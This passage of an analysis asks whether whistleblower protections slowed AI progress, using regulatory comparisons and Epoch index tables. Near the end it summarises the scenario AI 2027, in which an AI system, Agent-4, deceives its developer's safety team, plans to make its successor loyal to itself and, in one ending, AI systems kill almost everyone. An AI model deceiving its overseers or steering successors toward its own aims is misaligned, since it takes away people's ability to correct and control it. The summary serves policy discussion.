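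Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the company. Before restarting Millstone, Northeast had to show that its plants matched their safety documents, and each day of delay cost it money. In its suit against OpenAI, California has to show that the company's testing was unlawful, using evidence that the state says OpenAI has withheld, and delay favours the company.

Both insiders could also cite a written standard. Galatis compared what he saw with Millstone's safety documents, and CMS inspectors compared Theranos with the federal conditions for laboratories. The nearest equivalents in AI are the published frameworks that SB 53 makes binding on large developers, but each company writes its own framework, whereas Theranos did not choose the conditions it had to meet.

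The agencies had enough expertise to find things the insiders had missed. Time reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had 3,000 employees and four inspectors for every three plants, yet had overlooked problems at the Millstone nuclear plant for years. California has no comparable inspectors for AI. METR and Redwood Research have some of the skills such inspectors would need, but they work inside a laboratory by invitation.

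These powers usually came after disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring AI companies to seek approval for their most powerful models, cites a medicine containing a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. The next year, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to demand evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. The proposal would apply a similar rule to AI, starting before training, so a regulator could refuse permission without waiting for an insider to complain.

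Even a regulator like the NRC might be too slow for AI. The NRC took 114 days to restrict Unit 1, and CMS took about as long to declare Theranos's laboratory dangerous. Those delays were tolerable partly because the reactor and the laboratory would have gone on doing the same thing for years. Anthropic released three models in the seven weeks to 9 November 2026. A regulator that took four months to investigate a report about the first would have finished after the other two were released. It could still affect later models by ordering the company to change how it tests them, much as the NRC made Northeast's treatment of its staff a condition of restarting.

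## Whether the pace of development has changed

Each delay in 2026 affected one company. Testing whether AI development as a whole has slowed means comparing the best systems over time to see whether they improved more slowly once employees could report more safely. The most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale of general capability. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Only the differences between scores are therefore meaningful, as the site Globaia explains beside its own chart of the data.

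### The trend before and after the reforms

OpenAI dropped its exit terms in May 2024, ten days after it launched GPT-4o. SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. Both models had the highest score on the index when they came out, so they make convenient dividing lines. The table uses the scores that Epoch AI had published by 1 September 2026.

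| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's reforms | GPT-4 (March 2023), 126.2 | GPT-4o (May 2024), 128.8 | 2.6 | 2 |
| From the reforms to SB 53 | GPT-4o (May 2024), 128.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), 155.1 | 26.3 | 17 |
| Under SB 53 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), 155.1 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), 162.5 | 7.4 | 15 |

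Progress was much faster after the 2024 reforms than before them. The first row exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time and rivals needed a year to beat it. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which fits lines through all the record-holders, puts the rate at about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after.

The reforms probably did not cause the speed-up. Epoch's best estimate is that the faster period began on 8 April 2024, more than six weeks before OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements, although the 90% range runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

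SB 53 did not visibly change the rate either. The rate fell from 17 points a year to 15 between the second and third rows, but it was already 15 in the six months before the law took effect.

The summer of 2026 shows how easily an analyst could find a slowdown that hadn't happened. Claude Fable 5 set a record on 9 June that no model beat through the end of August. OpenAI began its first pauses after the Hugging Face attack in late July. On 1 September, an analyst measuring progress since GPT-5.2 Pro would have found a rate of about 10 points a year, a third lower than before SB 53. Two days later OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167, and the rate since December rose to about 16 points a year.

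### Why a steady line proves little

The index cannot show how fast AI would have advanced if employees had stayed silent. Berger and Lee could compare groups of companies when they studied the SEC's whistleblower rewards, but this is hard to do for AI because most of the leading American laboratories are headquartered in the same state and respond to the same news.

Chinese laboratories come closest to a comparison group, since SB 53 does not protect their staff. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese model on the index, DeepSeek-V3.2, was 8.6 points behind the record. By 1 September 2026 the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 5.2 points behind. Astra widened the gap to almost 10 points within days, which weakens any argument that American caution had let China catch up. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so a slowdown in California could eventually slow them too.

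SB 53 is also very new. Many models released in the first half of 2026 were probably well advanced before January, when the law clearly applied to very few companies. If the law makes managers more careful at the start of a project, the effect might not appear in the index until 2027 or later.

Other forces could hide a slowdown caused by whistleblower protections. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If fear of whistleblowers made the same researchers 10% slower, they would still work about 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI, and an outsider would see only the acceleration.

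The index also dates models by their public release. METR's estimate was for an internal model, not the one Anthropic released that week. If companies kept more of their best models in-house, as some staff were proposing in November, the index would show a slowdown even if development continued at the same pace.

### What a pause costs in index points

At 15 points a year, a two-week pause by every leading laboratory would reduce progress by about 0.6 points (15 × 2 ÷ 52). That is much smaller than Epoch's uncertainty about a single model. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

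Revisions to the index are also larger. Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and tests. In June, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but by September Epoch had raised both by more than a point. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch's older edition, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the newer one.

OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, 25 days in total. Stopping all work at every laboratory in the world for that long would have lowered the index by about one point. The pauses affected only part of one company's work, so their effect must have been smaller than that and can't be detected in these data.

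Based on a rough estimate from Epoch's projections, a general pause shorter than about three months would probably look like ordinary variation. The projections give a range that should contain the next record-holder nine times out of ten. In early December 2026, the bottom of that range is about 3.6 points below the trend line, which is nearly three months of progress at 15 points a year. Even a longer pause could go unnoticed if the next model was as far above the trend as Astra was.

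A small permanent slowdown would be harder still to detect. If reporting cut the pace by a tenth, from 15 points a year to 13.5, the index would take about two and a half years to fall 3.6 points behind. Both rates are within Epoch's 90% range for the period since April 2024, which is 13 to 18 points a year. Epoch's newer estimate, for the period since September 2024, is 14 points a year. Its two estimates therefore differ by 1 point, compared with the 1.5-point slowdown in this example.

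Stopping work at one company slows overall progress less because rivals are close behind. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro would have kept the record, with a score 0.8 points lower, for another 12 weeks until Astra passed both. This assumes that cancelling Fable 5 would not have changed what other companies built. A training pause could set Anthropic back more than a cancelled release by delaying its later models.

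Something similar has happened. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi writes that the US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release because of a jailbreak. He expected it back within about two weeks. Because the model was withdrawn after launch, it is not among the thirteen delays listed earlier, and his account does not mention a whistleblower. The public temporarily lost access to the highest-scoring model in the world, but the index does not show this because Epoch records when a model came out, not whether people can still use it.

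### Reports and the seven-week lead

The lead on the index changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The regulators in the Millstone and Theranos cases took about four months to act on a complaint. At that speed, an agency ruling on a complaint about the leading AI model would often do so after the lead had changed twice.

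Competition was even closer in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook a Google model that month on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. If any of the three companies had delayed its flagship by a month, customers could have bought a rival's.

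The Fable 5 withdrawal shows that officials can act within days, at least against a product that is already on sale.

### How reporting could slow the work

If reporting slows the whole industry, the most plausible mechanism is fear of exposure, which could make managers more careful even where nobody has reported anything. Research on fraud supports this idea, but it concerns conduct that the law punishes. No published message shows an AI executive postponing a launch for fear of a leak. This may be because such delays don't happen, or because executives would have no reason to record them.

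Reporting could also slow companies by taking staff away from development. A few resignations by safety researchers remove very little labour from organisations with thousands of employees. OpenAI and Anthropic moved larger numbers of staff onto security and safety work, but OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei did not attribute Anthropic's move to pressure from employees.

The best evidence concerns stricter testing, since OpenAI has said that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Its monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. If Halden, the invented laboratory, added that much monitoring to everything it does, it could run only 83% as much work on the same machines. If its computing power doubled every nine months, it would need about ten weeks of growth to recover. It would then advance at its old rate but stay about ten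 weeks behind its old schedule.

If every laboratory did the same, the index would fall by about three points, which is still just inside the normal range. The estimate also overstates OpenAI's loss, because OpenAI monitors models while they are running and uses much of its computing power for other things. But it shows that a permanent overhead can cause a larger loss than any of the pauses so far, and insiders who complain about poor monitoring are asking for this kind of overhead.

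### How reporting could leave the pace alone or raise it

When one company delays a release, rivals can fill the gap, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any of the arguments that reporting slows AI down. OpenAI filled its own gap when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship, depending on the planned October date.

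Companies may also respond to leaks with secrecy, as OpenAI's investigation of the Astra leak suggests. This could speed up launches by leaving fewer people able to object to them, but it also makes research less efficient, because teams that cannot read each other's results may repeat failed experiments. Secrecy could therefore speed up or slow down development overall.

Fear of lawsuits and leaks could also reduce the number of written warnings. Company lawyers who saw the emails about OpenAI's monitoring reach the New York Times have a reason to prefer that staff raise concerns in conversation, but a busy executive can forget a spoken warning more easily. This is a reasonable guess about how lawyers behave, but no public evidence shows that laboratories have discouraged written warnings.

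A leak about risks could also teach competitors how to build better models, as Joshua Achiam feared in 2024. The Information's report on Astra's design is the most likely example, but staff at several companies were already discussing such designs, so competitors may have learned little from it. Nobody has shown that any of them copied anything from the report.

Another argument, which events in 2026 do little to support, is that whistleblower laws reassure the public. Legislators who believe insiders will raise the alarm may feel less need for licences or inspections, which could slow companies much more than whistleblower laws would. But with SB 53 in force, California sued OpenAI, and both chambers of Congress considered giving the federal government power to stop dangerous work.

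A report could speed a company up by preventing an accident. Suppose fixing a fault would take Halden one week, and ignoring it carries a 30% chance of an incident that stops work for six weeks. Ignoring it would delay work by 1.8 weeks on average, so a manager who cared only about speed should listen to the employee. The repair saves time on average if the chance of an incident is above about 17%. OpenAI may have faced such a choice when its employees warned about monitoring.

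### The leaked memo in *AI 2027*

The most explicit account of how a leak could change the pace of AI is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, wrote it with the writer Scott Alexander and three others as a concrete forecast that people could check and criticise.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-4, to do most of its research. Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. In autumn 2027, the company's safety team finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and may be planning to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

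A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and the government puts its own officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain alongside the company's executives. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings:

- **Race.** The committee keeps Agent-4 at work with superficial fixes. It builds a successor that serves its own aims, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone.
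- **Slowdown.** The committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who prove that it has been deceiving the company. OpenBrain shuts it down and rebuilds from older systems whose reasoning people can read.

In AI 2027, the same leak comes before both endings, so even in that scenario a leak only forces a decision. The slowdown depends on several other assumptions: the safety team has written down a specific warning about a single system, the leak comes out while the company can still switch that system off, and the government joins an oversight committee within weeks, without waiting for a new law or a court. Most of the leaks of 2026 instead revealed things that had already happened, and that year's Axios report on unreleased models produced statements from politicians but no such committee.

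The company must also have a lead it can give up. Two months is a fairly realistic lead, slightly longer than the seven weeks for which the median model has kept its place on Epoch's index. But in the slowdown ending the government also gives OpenBrain its American competitors' computing power, which keeps it ahead while it rebuilds. Without that step, a domestic rival could have continued the race. The slowdown is also brief, since within months OpenBrain is building systems more capable than the one it shut down.

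Whistleblower protection plays almost no part in the AI 2027 scenario. The employee goes to a newspaper, a disclosure that neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect. When the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, it backs down after the company's staff protest, much as OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023.
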